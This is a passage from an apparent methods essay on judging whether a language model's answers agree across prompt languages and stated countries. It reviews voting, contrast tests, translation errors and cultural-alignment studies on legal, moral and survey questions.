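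Whether borrowing is justified depends on how similar the groups are. *Aspirin*, a worked example of the same technique, combines six studies of whether aspirin helps people survive after a heart attack. Borrowing from the other studies biases each study's result towards the common mean but makes it more precise. The technique assumes that the studies are exchangeable, meaning roughly that nobody had a reason beforehand to expect a larger effect in one than in another. Drug effects and batting averages plausibly cluster around a mean, but a legal system either imposes a duty to rescue or doesn't, and Germany's statute is no evidence of what English law requires.

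Partial pooling suits some legal questions. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the model's answers about Spain can help correct a wrong answer about Germany. But pooling can also hide differences that a regulation allows between states. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, lets each state set the age, from 13 to 16, at which children can consent to online services processing their data. An estimate that relies heavily on answers about other states would favour the most common age and misstate the law of a country that chose a different one.

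Estimating $k$ from the data, as the Stan case study does, only partly solves the problem. The more the groups differ, the smaller $k$ is and the less each group's estimate draws on the others. If $k$ were estimated only from the duty to rescue, the large difference between England and Germany would keep it small. But a handful of countries is too few to estimate $k$ reliably from one question, so a checker might fit one $k$ to hundreds of questions. If all countries agree on most of them, $k$ comes out large, and the method overrides the local answer on the few questions where a country differs.

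The checker can more safely borrow information about languages from other frames than information about laws. If the Turkish answers differ from the majority under many frames and on many subjects, the model is probably weak in Turkish, and the checker can give those answers less weight. Romney and colleagues likewise give more weight to informants who know more, and estimate each informant's knowledge from how well that person agrees with the others. But they assume that an informant is equally competent on every question. A model may answer poorly in Turkish about most countries and still answer questions about Turkish law best in Turkish, so the checker should look at each frame before reducing a language's weight there.

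### Questions that depend on no frame

The pooled vote remains the better choice when the right answer is the same everywhere, as with the melting point of lead or the validity of a logical argument. Votes from all languages then address the same question, so splitting them by country would leave fewer votes in each group with no benefit.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, tested voting across languages on CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages. They gave the model each question in one language and told it to reason in another, then translate the answer back. Direct answers in the original language were right 54.6% of the time. A vote over thirteen answers reasoned in the original language raised accuracy to 61.2%, and a vote over one answer from each of the thirteen languages raised it to 72.3%. Most of the gain therefore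 came from using different languages rather than from taking more answers in one language.

Even on such questions, the majority isn't always the best guide. Diskind and colleagues also tested facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. On these, a majority vote improved accuracy over direct answers by 15.3 percentage points, and a rule that can side with the minority improved it by 16.0. On the widely known facts of CLIKE, the majority vote did slightly better, with a gain of 17.6 points compared with 17.4. These differences are small but make sense, because if only Japanese texts mention a fact, the answer that the model finds through Japanese may be the only right one. The fact is still the same for everyone, so it is reasonable to pool votes across languages, but the result may still be wrong.

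The CLIKE results suggest how many right answers a vote can discard. At least one of the thirteen languages led to the right answer for 86.3% of the questions, while the vote got 72.3% right. Diskind and colleagues warn that the higher figure may be inflated, since thirteen attempts will sometimes hit the right answer by luck. A vote within a frame can also discard a right answer. If only the German answer about German law differs from the rest, it may be correct, so the checker should read it before accepting the majority answer.

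*x1* (2026) reports that a vote over ten languages also substantially outperformed the original models in mathematics. It did not test the vote on its cultural datasets, because one lacked reference answers and the others were not designed for multilingual tests, so its results give no reason to expect a similar gain on questions about norms.

It isn't always obvious whether a question depends on a frame, and people disagree about this in medicine. A survey in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) presents two positions for people to choose between: medical answers should rest on current science regardless of language, or they should reflect the medical approaches of the culture whose language the question uses. The survey leaves open which position fits which kind of question. A single consultation may include some questions that depend on a frame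 and others that don't. For example, the rules on who may buy a painkiller without a prescription depend on the country, but the dose at which it damages the liver doesn't.

The second position also relies on guessing the patient's culture from the language of the question. A checker avoids this guess by stating the culture separately.

If it is unclear whether a rule varies by country, the checker should state the frame. If the rule turns out to be the same everywhere, the extra prompts have cost money, but the answers can still go into one vote. If the rule varies and the prompts left the country open, nobody can tell from the verdicts which country each answer assumed. Evidence that the rule is the same everywhere has to come from statutes or experts, since matching answers don't prove it.

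### What stating the frame costs

The number of replies needed grows with the number of frames. A pooled vote on one question takes 50 replies if there are five languages with ten replies each. Covering the seven places in the duty-to-rescue example takes 350. If the checker is limited to 50, it gets about one reply for each combination of language and place, which is too few to tell whether a language gives a different verdict consistently or only by chance.

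Dividing the votes can also make the result less reliable. If independent answers are each right with probability 0.8, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, and a majority of 35 more than 99.9%. Dividing the votes loses that extra accuracy on a question with the same answer everywhere. Pooling all 35 votes wouldn't provide it for the duty to rescue in England, because 30 of them would be about other places.

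The loss is smaller in practice because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) examined voting by small models on multilingual exam questions with images. Voting helped in physics and mathematics, but more attempts apparently couldn't make up for the models' lack of knowledge in the weakest subjects, such as social studies.

A vote may need only a few languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency* compared every combination of its eleven languages on school mathematics. The best pair, English and Russian, averaged 90.8%, the best six languages 92.1% and all eleven 91.3%. The scores for the smaller groups are inflated because the researchers picked the best combinations after seeing the results on the same 250 problems. Romney and colleagues report good results from as few as four informants in familiar areas of culture, but four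 people are likely to be more independent than one model answering in four languages.

Agreement is a coarse measure in small groups. With five languages and a yes-or-no question, it can only be 1, 0.6 or 0.4, so one differing answer lowers it from 1 to 0.6. The checker should average agreement over many questions before using it to rank models.

To save money, the checker could start with two languages per frame and add the others only where those two disagree. For the seven places, it would start with 14 combinations of language and place instead of 35. This would save a lot if disagreements are rare, but it would miss errors where the model gives the same wrong answer in both starting languages and would have given a different one in a third.

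## Which disagreements signal an error and which errors go unseen

Even matching answers about the same country's law can be wrong. To catch more errors, a checker has to decide beforehand how the verdict should behave when the language changes and when the frame changes. This gives three checks:

| Check | What must hold | What someone must know beforehand | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
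| Within-frame agreement | Under one frame, the verdict is the same in every prompt language | That the translations match and the frame has a single answer | The same wrong answer in every language |
| Contrast test | The verdict changes with the frame | That the right answers differ between the two frames | The two right answers the wrong way round |
| Common floor | The verdict is the same under every frame and in every language | Which verdict every frame must share | Any error on a question outside the list |

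People disagree about which moral verdicts belong on the common floor, but the check works the same way whatever the list contains.

Within-frame agreement is the easiest of these checks to run because it needs no answer key. The contrast test requires someone to know, for example, that English and German law differ on the duty to rescue. If the label records only that they differ, a model passes even if it wrongly says that England imposes the duty and Germany does not. Recording the correct answer for each country would catch this error, but it means writing an answer key for that question. The contrast test therefore suits a sample of questions whose answers someone has looked up, to help estimate how far to trust the model on the rest.

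People don't always agree on whether an answer varies by country. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) sorts exam questions from 86 countries into four classes. Region-agnostic questions, such as physics problems, have the same answer everywhere. Region-conditional ones, such as the voting age, have answers that vary by country. The other two classes cover fixed facts about a particular place, one for widely documented facts and the other for facts known mainly from local sources. Two annotators independently labelled 100 questions and chose the same class for 76 of them. GPT-5.5, which labelled the whole collection, matched an annotator's label about 80% of the time.

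Some of these mix-ups, such as confusing well-known and little-known facts about Ghana, are harmless for a checker. But if someone labels the voting age region-agnostic, a model that correctly gives different ages for two countries will fail. Some of the medical tests that *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* reviews carried this risk because their answer key for every language came from Spanish doctors, with no input from doctors from other countries.

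### Agreement about the wrong country

A single comparison between England and Germany can expose a model that answers "yes" to the duty-to-rescue question under every frame, because the answer should differ between the two countries. Adding more languages can't expose this error.

Such a model is consistent but lacks frame adherence, which is how far an answer follows the rules or norms of the stated frame. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) draws the same distinction for personas, which are descriptions of the user in the prompt. A model that gives a user from Mexico the American answer in every language is perfectly consistent but ignores the persona. If it follows the persona only in Spanish, it is inconsistent across languages. The paper therefore measures consistency and adherence separately.

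Accuracy doesn't determine consistency either. Suppose a model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right in each of two languages. If it gets the same questions wrong in both, its answers always match. If its errors don't overlap, its answers match only 20% of the time.

When an answer key exists, Diskind and colleagues sort pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, then check whether consistency improves within each group. Without this step, a gain in consistency might only reflect a gain in accuracy. The method works for open questions, where two wrong answers can differ. Two wrong yes-or-no verdicts always match, so knowing whether each verdict is right already determines whether they agree.

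In the hypothetical vote on the duty to rescue, only the French-language verdict stayed the same for England and Germany, so a contrast test within each language would have picked out French without any vote. The test would also have caught the mistake if all five languages had made it, when the vote would have been unanimous and wrong.

### A test in which the answer has to change

The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. Testing a model only on American questions can't show whether it adjusts its answers to the country. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) introduces a contrast test for this purpose, LocalNewsQA. Its core is 1,700 questions in English, each paired with two countries that have different right answers. The questions cover 17 countries and topics such as public bodies, education and sport.

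GPT-5.4 proposed the candidate questions. The researchers kept one only if retrieved sources supported the answers for both countries, the two answers differed, and the wording didn't reveal the country. The country appears in the context around the question. Each question has four options, including the right answers for both countries. For example, in a question about the paired names of the kindergarten years for four- and five-year-olds, the answer is "JK-SK" for Canada and "Pre-K-K" for the United States.

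That example isn't perfect, because it mentions "a province", which already points to Canada. Three annotators reviewed 50 of the paired questions, and a majority accepted 46. They rejected three of the other four because the answers for the two countries didn't clearly differ. Even a perfect model could therefore fail a few percent of the pairs.

Let $s(a \mid f)$ be the score that a model gives to option $a$ when the prompt names country $f$, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the right answers for countries 1 and 2. The model switches correctly if it prefers each answer under its own country:

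$$s(a_1 \mid 1) > s(a_2 \mid 1) \quad \text{and} \quad s(a_2 \mid 2) > s(a_1 \mid 2).$$

A stricter measure requires the right answer to beat all the other options in both cases.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the test to check whether models switch more often when their training documents are labeled with web address, country and continent. They call models trained this way MAPLE. When the test prompts included the country, a one-billion-parameter model switched correctly on 6.04% of pairs after training without the labels and on 7.78% after training with them. For three-billion-parameter models, the rates were 21.36% and 24.13%. When the prompts left out the country, the rate was necessarily zero, because the two prompts in each pair were identical.

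The labels helped a little, but all these rates are low. Choosing between the two right answers by coin flip, separately for each country, would pass 25% of pairs. Small models from other developers, such as the Qwen and Gemma families, also passed no more than about 25%. On the stricter measure, the larger MAPLE model passed 8.8%, while guessing among four options would pass 6.25%. These models are much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model would fail.

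Every LocalNewsQA question is in English, so translation can't cause a failure. To test locale-conditioned aggregation, a checker would translate each pair into several languages, then measure within-frame agreement and switching on the same questions. The checker would also need pairs with legal or moral verdicts, because LocalNewsQA asks for facts.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossLex*, provide such pairs for law. They describe a situation in neutral terms and ask what follows under the law of China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and German law may require the consent of a legal representative. The test covers 55 such legal issues. In one task, the prompt names a single jurisdiction, and in another, the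 model has to match several conclusions to the three jurisdictions:

| Model | One named jurisdiction | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |

A model that answers all the single-jurisdiction questions correctly also passes any contrast test built from those questions. Scores on these questions are inflated, though, because Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three AI models agreed on the answer, which removes many of the hard ones. They note that agreement among models doesn't guarantee legal validity, and they had two legally trained reviewers check each remaining question.

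The low matching scores are harder to explain, since the three AI models, which included GPT-5.5 and an earlier Gemini, had agreed on those questions too. GPT-5.6 matched each jurisdiction correctly only about half the time, which implies that when it failed, it usually got all three wrong. If it had only swapped two countries, the third would still have been right, so trouble with the answer format could be part of the cause. Whatever the cause, the results support using prompts that name one jurisdiction at a time.

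### One country, four languages

Switzerland publishes an official booklet on each federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the booklets' short summaries to nine models and told them to answer only yes or no. The study covers 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and excludes two others in which yes and no didn't mean support and opposition.

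This is a good test of within-frame agreement, because the country is the same throughout and the translations are the government's own. The title and date stayed in German in all four versions, so the Romansh prompt, for example, wasn't purely Romansh. The settings kept random variation to a minimum. Six of the models answered as follows:

| Model | Agreement | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
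|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Agreement is the share of votes on which all usable answers matched. Barmettler dropped refusals from the comparison, which matters most for Mistral because it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Its 82% rate of "yes" answers in Romansh rests on about 28 answers, and on the votes where it refused in Romansh, the comparison covers at most three languages. If the refusals counted as "no", the Romansh rate would be about 48%, still far above the 17% in German. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Llama and Mistral showed statistically significant differences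 between languages, and all of Llama's involved Italian.

Qwen and Grok have the same rate of agreement across the four languages, but Grok's is less impressive because it answered "no" to nearly everything, so its answers would often have matched by chance. If each model's answers in the four languages had been independent, with the yes rates in the table, all four would have matched on about 61% of votes for Grok and about 12% for Qwen. A checker should therefore report how often a model gives each verdict alongside its agreement rate.

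GPT-5.4's 97.9% agreement means that its position hardly depends on the language, which is desirable in itself but doesn't show that the position is right. Referendums are about what the country should do, and Swiss citizens who read the same booklet vote differently.

The model may also have memorised the results, which could lead it to give the same answer in every language without evaluating the proposals. Its German answers matched the actual outcome on 97.9% of votes, and Barmettler considers memorisation the most serious reason to doubt such figures. For models with known release dates, the match rate did not drop significantly on votes held after release, but there were few such votes, with only eight each for Llama and Cohere's Command A.

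### Errors that languages share

Errors that a model makes in every language are the hardest to find, because the matching answers look reliable. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) counted 11,401 pairs in which a model gave the same answer in two languages. In 225 of them (1.97%), both answers were wrong, and comparing the two answers can't reveal these errors.

This rate excludes questions that every language got wrong, because the study counted a shared error only if at least two other languages had the right answer. Comparing all the study's languages would therefore have exposed each of the 225 shared errors, but a check that stops after two matching languages would miss them. Even the full comparison would miss errors shared by every language.

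The same study compared the model's written reasoning in the two languages. Answer pairs with dissimilar reasoning tended to come from hard questions, and shared errors were concentrated in those pairs. A reviewer with limited time could therefore start with matching verdicts that rest on different reasons. If the German answer cites a statute and the French one cites a general moral duty, the match may be a coincidence.

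Romanou and colleagues looked for facts that models lack in any language by testing them on questions about particular places, in both English and the original language. On 13.6% of the questions, 23 models taken together did no better than chance in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these failures. The count excludes region-conditional questions because an answer that is wrong for one country might be right for another.

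Comparing answers across languages catches some of this ignorance. If a model guesses blindly among four options in each of two languages, its answers match only a quarter of the time, so most of these guesses would show up as disagreements. The match rate rises to half for yes-or-no questions. If the model has a default, such as assuming that a duty exists, its answers may nearly always match.

### Answers that agree because they say little

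"You may have to help in some circumstances" is true of both German and English law, since England has exceptions to its general rule. If a model gives this answer in five languages, a checker will record five "unclear" verdicts and full agreement, although the user has learned almost nothing. A contrast test between England and Germany would catch the problem, because the verdict stays the same when it should differ. On questions without such a contrast, the only warning is a high share of "unclear" verdicts.

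Lists have the same effect, because an answer that covers the rules of five countries can be identical in every language without choosing one. Stating the country should make such lists less common, but a checker still has to decide how to count those that remain. Even for short factual questions, the AI judge that Mor-Lan and colleagues used found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18.2% of replies. Some of these were presumably wrong rather than vague.

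Dropping refusals can also raise agreement. Under the Swiss study's rule, a model that answered in German and refused in the other three languages would score 100%, because there is no other answer to compare with the German one. Barmettler avoided an extreme case by leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98% of the questions in German but only 54% in Romansh. When the prompt contained the full booklet, it refused 13% in German. A model that answers a question in one language and refuses it in another treats users differently, so a checker should report this as a separate kind of disagreement.

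### Disagreements that mislead

A disagreement doesn't show which language is wrong, and the error can be in the English answer even though models have usually seen more English. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested three models that had to accept or reject candidate answers to exam questions in many languages. When a judgment differed from the English one, it could be a new error or the correction of an English error. For the judging model Jev, most differences were new errors, usually wrong answers that it accepted, while Qwen's came mainly from rejecting right answers. Counting the differences alone wouldn't reveal that the two models departed from English for opposite reasons.

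Sometimes answers in two languages differ and both are correct, because the translation changed the question. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found such translation errors in a widely used set of human-translated mathematics problems. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of the price. In the German version, every glass after the first gets the discount. Four glasses therefore cost $16 in English and $14 in German, and a model that gives both figures has solved both problems correctly. Replacing "may" with "must" when translating a legal question would similarly change what is being asked.

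Roh, Ju and Lee (2025), in *XLQA*, screened for translation errors by having GPT-4.1 translate each question back into English and judge whether the meaning had changed. They discarded 10.8% of the translated items, mostly because of mistranslated cultural terms or ambiguous phrases. Back-translation can miss an error if translating back into English happens to reverse it. It also can't detect when a name refers to something else locally. For example, a model asked in Korean how long the Twin Towers took to build may answer about the LG Twin Towers in South Korea, even if the translation is correct.

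Using several models helps to tell faulty translations from faulty answers. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* retranslated questions that most of the strong models failed in a particular language. If unrelated models all answer a question differently in Turkish than in other languages, the Turkish wording is worth checking before concluding that the models are wrong. The study also traced some apparent failures to the software that extracts the answers. Such software might, for example, read a fine of "1.500 euros", which means fifteen hundred in German, as one and a half.

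### Errors excused as local differences

Dividing answers by frame reduces the number of comparisons that can expose an error, from 45 pairs to 20 in the invented example about England and Germany. With $L$ languages and $F$ frames, the share of pairs that remain is

$$\frac{L-1}{FL-1}.$$

With five languages and the seven places in the duty-to-rescue example, the checker compares only answers about the same place, which make up 70 of 595 pairs, or about 12%. If it treated every language as its own culture, it would have no pairs left to compare and could never find a contradiction.

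Most of the excluded pairs become useful if someone has looked up the law. In 150 of them, one answer is about England and the other is about a place with a duty to rescue, so the verdicts should differ. In the other 375, both places impose a duty, so the verdicts should match. Without knowing the law, a checker can't tell whether a difference between the answers for France and Spain reflects the two countries' laws or a mistake.

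A checker who explains disagreements only after seeing them can mistake any error for local knowledge unless the answers are also verified. Roh and colleagues partly worked in this order. They collected answers in eight languages and flagged a question as dependent on place when an answer differed in meaning from the English one. Because an error in one language would also trigger the flag, they had three people check whether each answer was correct and its source supported it, and kept only questions on which at least two agreed.

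German- and French-speaking Swiss cantons often vote differently, so someone might excuse a model that changes its vote with the language by saying it reflects that language's speakers. Barmettler compared the gaps between the models' German and French answers with the gaps between the cantons' actual votes and found no significant relation (a correlation of −0.23). This result doesn't support the excuse, but the evidence isn't strong, because with 48 votes the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. The excuse also wouldn't justify a model that treats the question as being about Switzerland when asked in German and about a single language region when asked in French.

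A checker can limit such excuses by choosing the frames before seeing any answers and accepting a difference between frames only if a statute or another source supports it. If the German and French answers about Swiss law then conflict, nobody can dismiss the conflict by inventing a separate frame for French-speaking Switzerland.

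## How far models follow the prompt language and how far a stated country

A model that answers a moral question differently in German and in Hindi may be drawing on what German and Hindi speakers have written about it. If so, the prompt language would already have some of the effect of stating a country. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers with the judgments of people who speak those languages. They have also named a country in the prompt and measured how much closer the model's answers came to those of people in that country.

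### Matching the people who speak the language

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, put moral questions to 13 models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models reasoned step by step in the prompt language and then judged whether an action was permissible. Two of the four question sets used English-language verdicts as the answer key, and a third used verdicts from Chinese annotators. The fourth, UniMoral, used verdicts that people had given separately in each of the six languages.

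Russian prompts produced the closest match to the Chinese annotators, with an F1 score of 0.51 (on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match). English prompts also did better than Chinese ones, though the gaps were small. These results are evidence against the idea that prompting in Chinese gives a model access to Chinese judgments, especially since Farid and colleagues had machine-translated these questions from Chinese, which should have given the Chinese versions an advantage.

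On UniMoral, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores are harder to interpret because each language has its own answer key. If the Hindi-speaking annotators disagreed with one another more often than the English-speaking ones, any model would score lower in Hindi. A better test would check whether a model's Hindi answers match Hindi speakers' answers more closely than its English answers do. Only the Chinese questions allow this kind of comparison.

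The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had a second AI model classify the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was more common. The researchers note that this fits research on South Asian ethics. But the models' verdicts matched people's verdicts least well in Hindi, so giving reasons that fit a culture doesn't guarantee that a model will reach the same verdicts as people from that culture.

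This study includes recent model families such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but no models larger than 70 billion parameters. Larger models may depend less on English.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. This difference may not be due to culture alone, because, as Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) point out in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, both the language of the story and the language in which the model reasoned had changed. To separate the two, they told models which language to reason in, so a model might read a story in English and reason in Chinese, or the reverse.

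The study used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. It tested thirteen models, but only nine completed all four combinations of languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, for example, didn't reason in Chinese even when told to.

Let $Y(s, r)$ be the percentage of posters that a model condemns when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effect of each language is the average size of the change when only that language switches between English (EN) and Chinese (ZH):

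$$\Delta_{\text{story}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\mathrm{ZH},\mathrm{EN}) - Y(\mathrm{EN},\mathrm{EN})| + |Y(\mathrm{ZH},\mathrm{ZH}) - Y(\mathrm{EN},\mathrm{ZH})|\big),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(\mathrm{EN},\mathrm{ZH}) - Y(\mathrm{EN},\mathrm{EN})| + |Y(\mathrm{ZH},\mathrm{ZH}) - Y(\mathrm{ZH},\mathrm{EN})|\big).$$

On the Reddit dilemmas, switching the reasoning language changed the percentage by 7.16 points on average, and switching the story language changed it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. Li and colleagues say the reasoning language produced roughly twice the variance, but these figures are average shifts, not variances. Models differed widely. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, shifted by more than 20 points when the reasoning language changed, while Claude Sonnet 4 shifted by less than 3 when either language changed.

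Counting individual verdicts gives a different result. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching the story language flipped more verdicts than switching the reasoning language in seven of the nine models. Both results can be true because opposite flips cancel out in the percentage of "wrong" verdicts. If a translated story flips ten verdicts each way, for example, the percentage stays the same. Switching the reasoning language apparently pushes verdicts more in one direction. A question-by-question comparison counts every flip, so the finding that reasoning language matters twice as much doesn't carry over to it.

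Most of the evidence suggests that these shifts are not cultural. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking hardly changed between language conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The models mostly applied the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. This did not bring them closer to the Chinese answer key, in which half of the posters are condemned. The models condemned about 30% on average, and most condemned even fewer when both story and reasoning were in Chinese.

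A simpler cause may be the length of the reasoning, since the models' Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as their English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Li and colleagues also mention that people judge more leniently in a foreign language. A shift in a model's verdicts needn't mean that it has adopted Chinese morals, just as a German who judges more leniently in English hasn't adopted English ones.

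The size of the effect is uncertain too, because some models ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among models that reliably followed it, the reasoning language shifted the percentage on the Chinese dilemmas 1.62 times as much as the story language did. Anyone who compares answers across languages should therefore record the reasoning language. If a model reasons in English whatever the prompt language, its answers may agree more often without being better informed about the countries concerned.

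Sometimes the prompt language shifts results in the direction cultural psychology predicts. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), Chinese prompts for landscape pictures produced more objects per picture than English ones (10.7 against 8.9), in line with research on East Asian perception. The expected difference in spatial framing did not appear, so one result in the predicted direction is weak evidence that other differences between languages are cultural.

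### What changes when the prompt names a country

Japanese pumpkins are mostly green. When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange", but when the question is about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green". *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a model may have local knowledge but not apply it until the prompt names the country.

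They tested seven models with questions that offered a choice between a local answer and another, often American, one. For instance, the model had to choose the likelier name for someone in a given place. They asked each question in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". These two choices, language and stated country, give four versions of every question. Their measure, the explicit–implicit localization gap, compares two of the four:

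$$\text{gap} = P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{English, country named}) - P(\text{local answer} \mid \text{local language, no country}).$$

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 for Bengali with Aya-8B, a small multilingual model. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion version, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version.

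The formula mixes two effects, because both the language and the mention of the country differ between its terms. A model that reads Bengali badly would show a large gap even if naming Bangladesh did nothing. Writing $P(\ell, c)$ for the chance of a local answer in language $\ell$ when the prompt names country $c$, and $P(\ell, \varnothing)$ when it names none, one can split the gap:

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{P(\text{local}, c) - P(\text{local}, \varnothing)}_{\text{effect of naming the country}} + \underbrace{P(\text{English}, c) - P(\text{local}, c)}_{\text{effect of switching to English}}.$$

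Suppose a model gives the local answer 55% of the time when asked in Bengali with no country named, 80% in Bengali with the country named, and 90% in English with the country named. Naming the country accounts for 25 points of the 35-point increase, and switching to English accounts for the other 10. Those 10 points matter when comparing languages because the answers differ even though both prompts name the same country.

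When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word in front of the question, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, the gap shrank dramatically in all models and languages. The models could evidently process the question and produce the local answer, so poor Bengali can't fully explain the measured gaps. The result also means that stray details can signal a country. A question about German law that mentions pounds or a street in Leeds gives the model two conflicting cues, so a checker should remove such details or adapt them to the country named.

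These results come from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Aya, which are all old models. The questions also test knowledge of names, cities and customs, so the results don't show whether naming a country helps as much with values.

### Comparing models with survey respondents in eleven countries

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an early experiment with values, told models which country to answer for, but only in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) compared the effect of language with that of a stated culture. It put 63 questions from two international surveys, Hofstede's Values Survey Module and the World Values Survey, to ten models for eleven countries, each paired with one language. For each country, every model answered four versions of each question twelve times each, giving 332,640 responses in total.

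One version of the prompt asked only the question, in the local language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn left it out of most of their analysis because models switched between answering as a human and as a machine. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as unimportant because an AI doesn't need any. Another version, also in the local language, asked for the perspective of "a human." The rest asked for the perspective of a specific nationality, such as "a Turkish person," in either the local language or English.

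They then compared the answers with those of survey respondents in two ways. For a single question, they checked whether the models' answers rose and fell from country to country as people's answers do. For a single country, they checked whether the models' answers to 23 questions formed the same profile as its people's answers. The average correlations were:

| What they compared | Local language, no culture named | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
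|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between countries, Hofstede's six dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Differences between countries, 23 World Values Survey questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Profile of one country over the same 23 questions | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming the culture in the prompt improved the match on every measure. Once the culture was named, using the local language instead of English brought no consistent benefit. The match was clearly worse on Hofstede's dimensions, somewhat worse on differences in the World Values Survey and marginally better for country profiles.

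Changing only the prompt language still made answers vary between countries. On the World Values Survey questions, they varied almost as much as when an English prompt named the culture, and on Hofstede's questions they varied more. But most of the variation caused by language didn't match the differences between people in those countries, so someone who interpreted it as cultural would often be wrong about which country holds which view.

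Some of this variation probably comes from the survey translations. One question is about "having casual sex" in English, sex with frequently changing partners in German, and sex outside marriage in Arabic. People and models that answer these versions differently do not necessarily disagree.

Naming the culture was far from sufficient. Except when the prompt asked for an Arab perspective, the models' profiles matched respondents in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan better than those in the other seven countries, usually by a wide margin. When an English prompt asked for the perspective of an Indian person, the answers correlated 0.20 with those of Indian respondents and 0.72 with those of Americans. The English prompt for an Arab perspective had an odd effect. The answers it produced matched Iranians better than Americans (0.67 against 0.47), and they matched respondents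 in Brazil, China, India, Iran, Russia and Turkey better than the answers to those countries' own prompts did:

| Respondents in | English prompt naming their own country | English prompt asking for an Arab perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Iran | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Russia | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Turkey | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The Arab prompt seems to have moved the models away from their usual answers in general, in a way that happened to suit several countries. The prompts for India and Turkey moved them less. A contrast test between, say, India and the United States would detect that the answer changed, but not that the new answer fits Iran better than India.

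The models' answers were also too uniform on some of the questions that divide countries most. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn measure variation between countries as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the variation was 0.59 among people, compared with 0.10 among the models when only the prompt language changed and 0.29 when an English prompt named the culture. For abortion, the figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18. On these questions, a model's answers in different languages can agree closely whichever culture the prompt names, because the model hardly adapts to any culture.

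The newest models here date from around the end of 2024, and several, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are older.

### American and Chinese models

Two studies from 2025 vary both the language and a stated nationality. They cover only the United States and China, and include somewhat newer models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten American and ten Chinese models with thousands of people from both countries. The models answered in English or Chinese, either as an American, as a Chinese person or with no nationality given.

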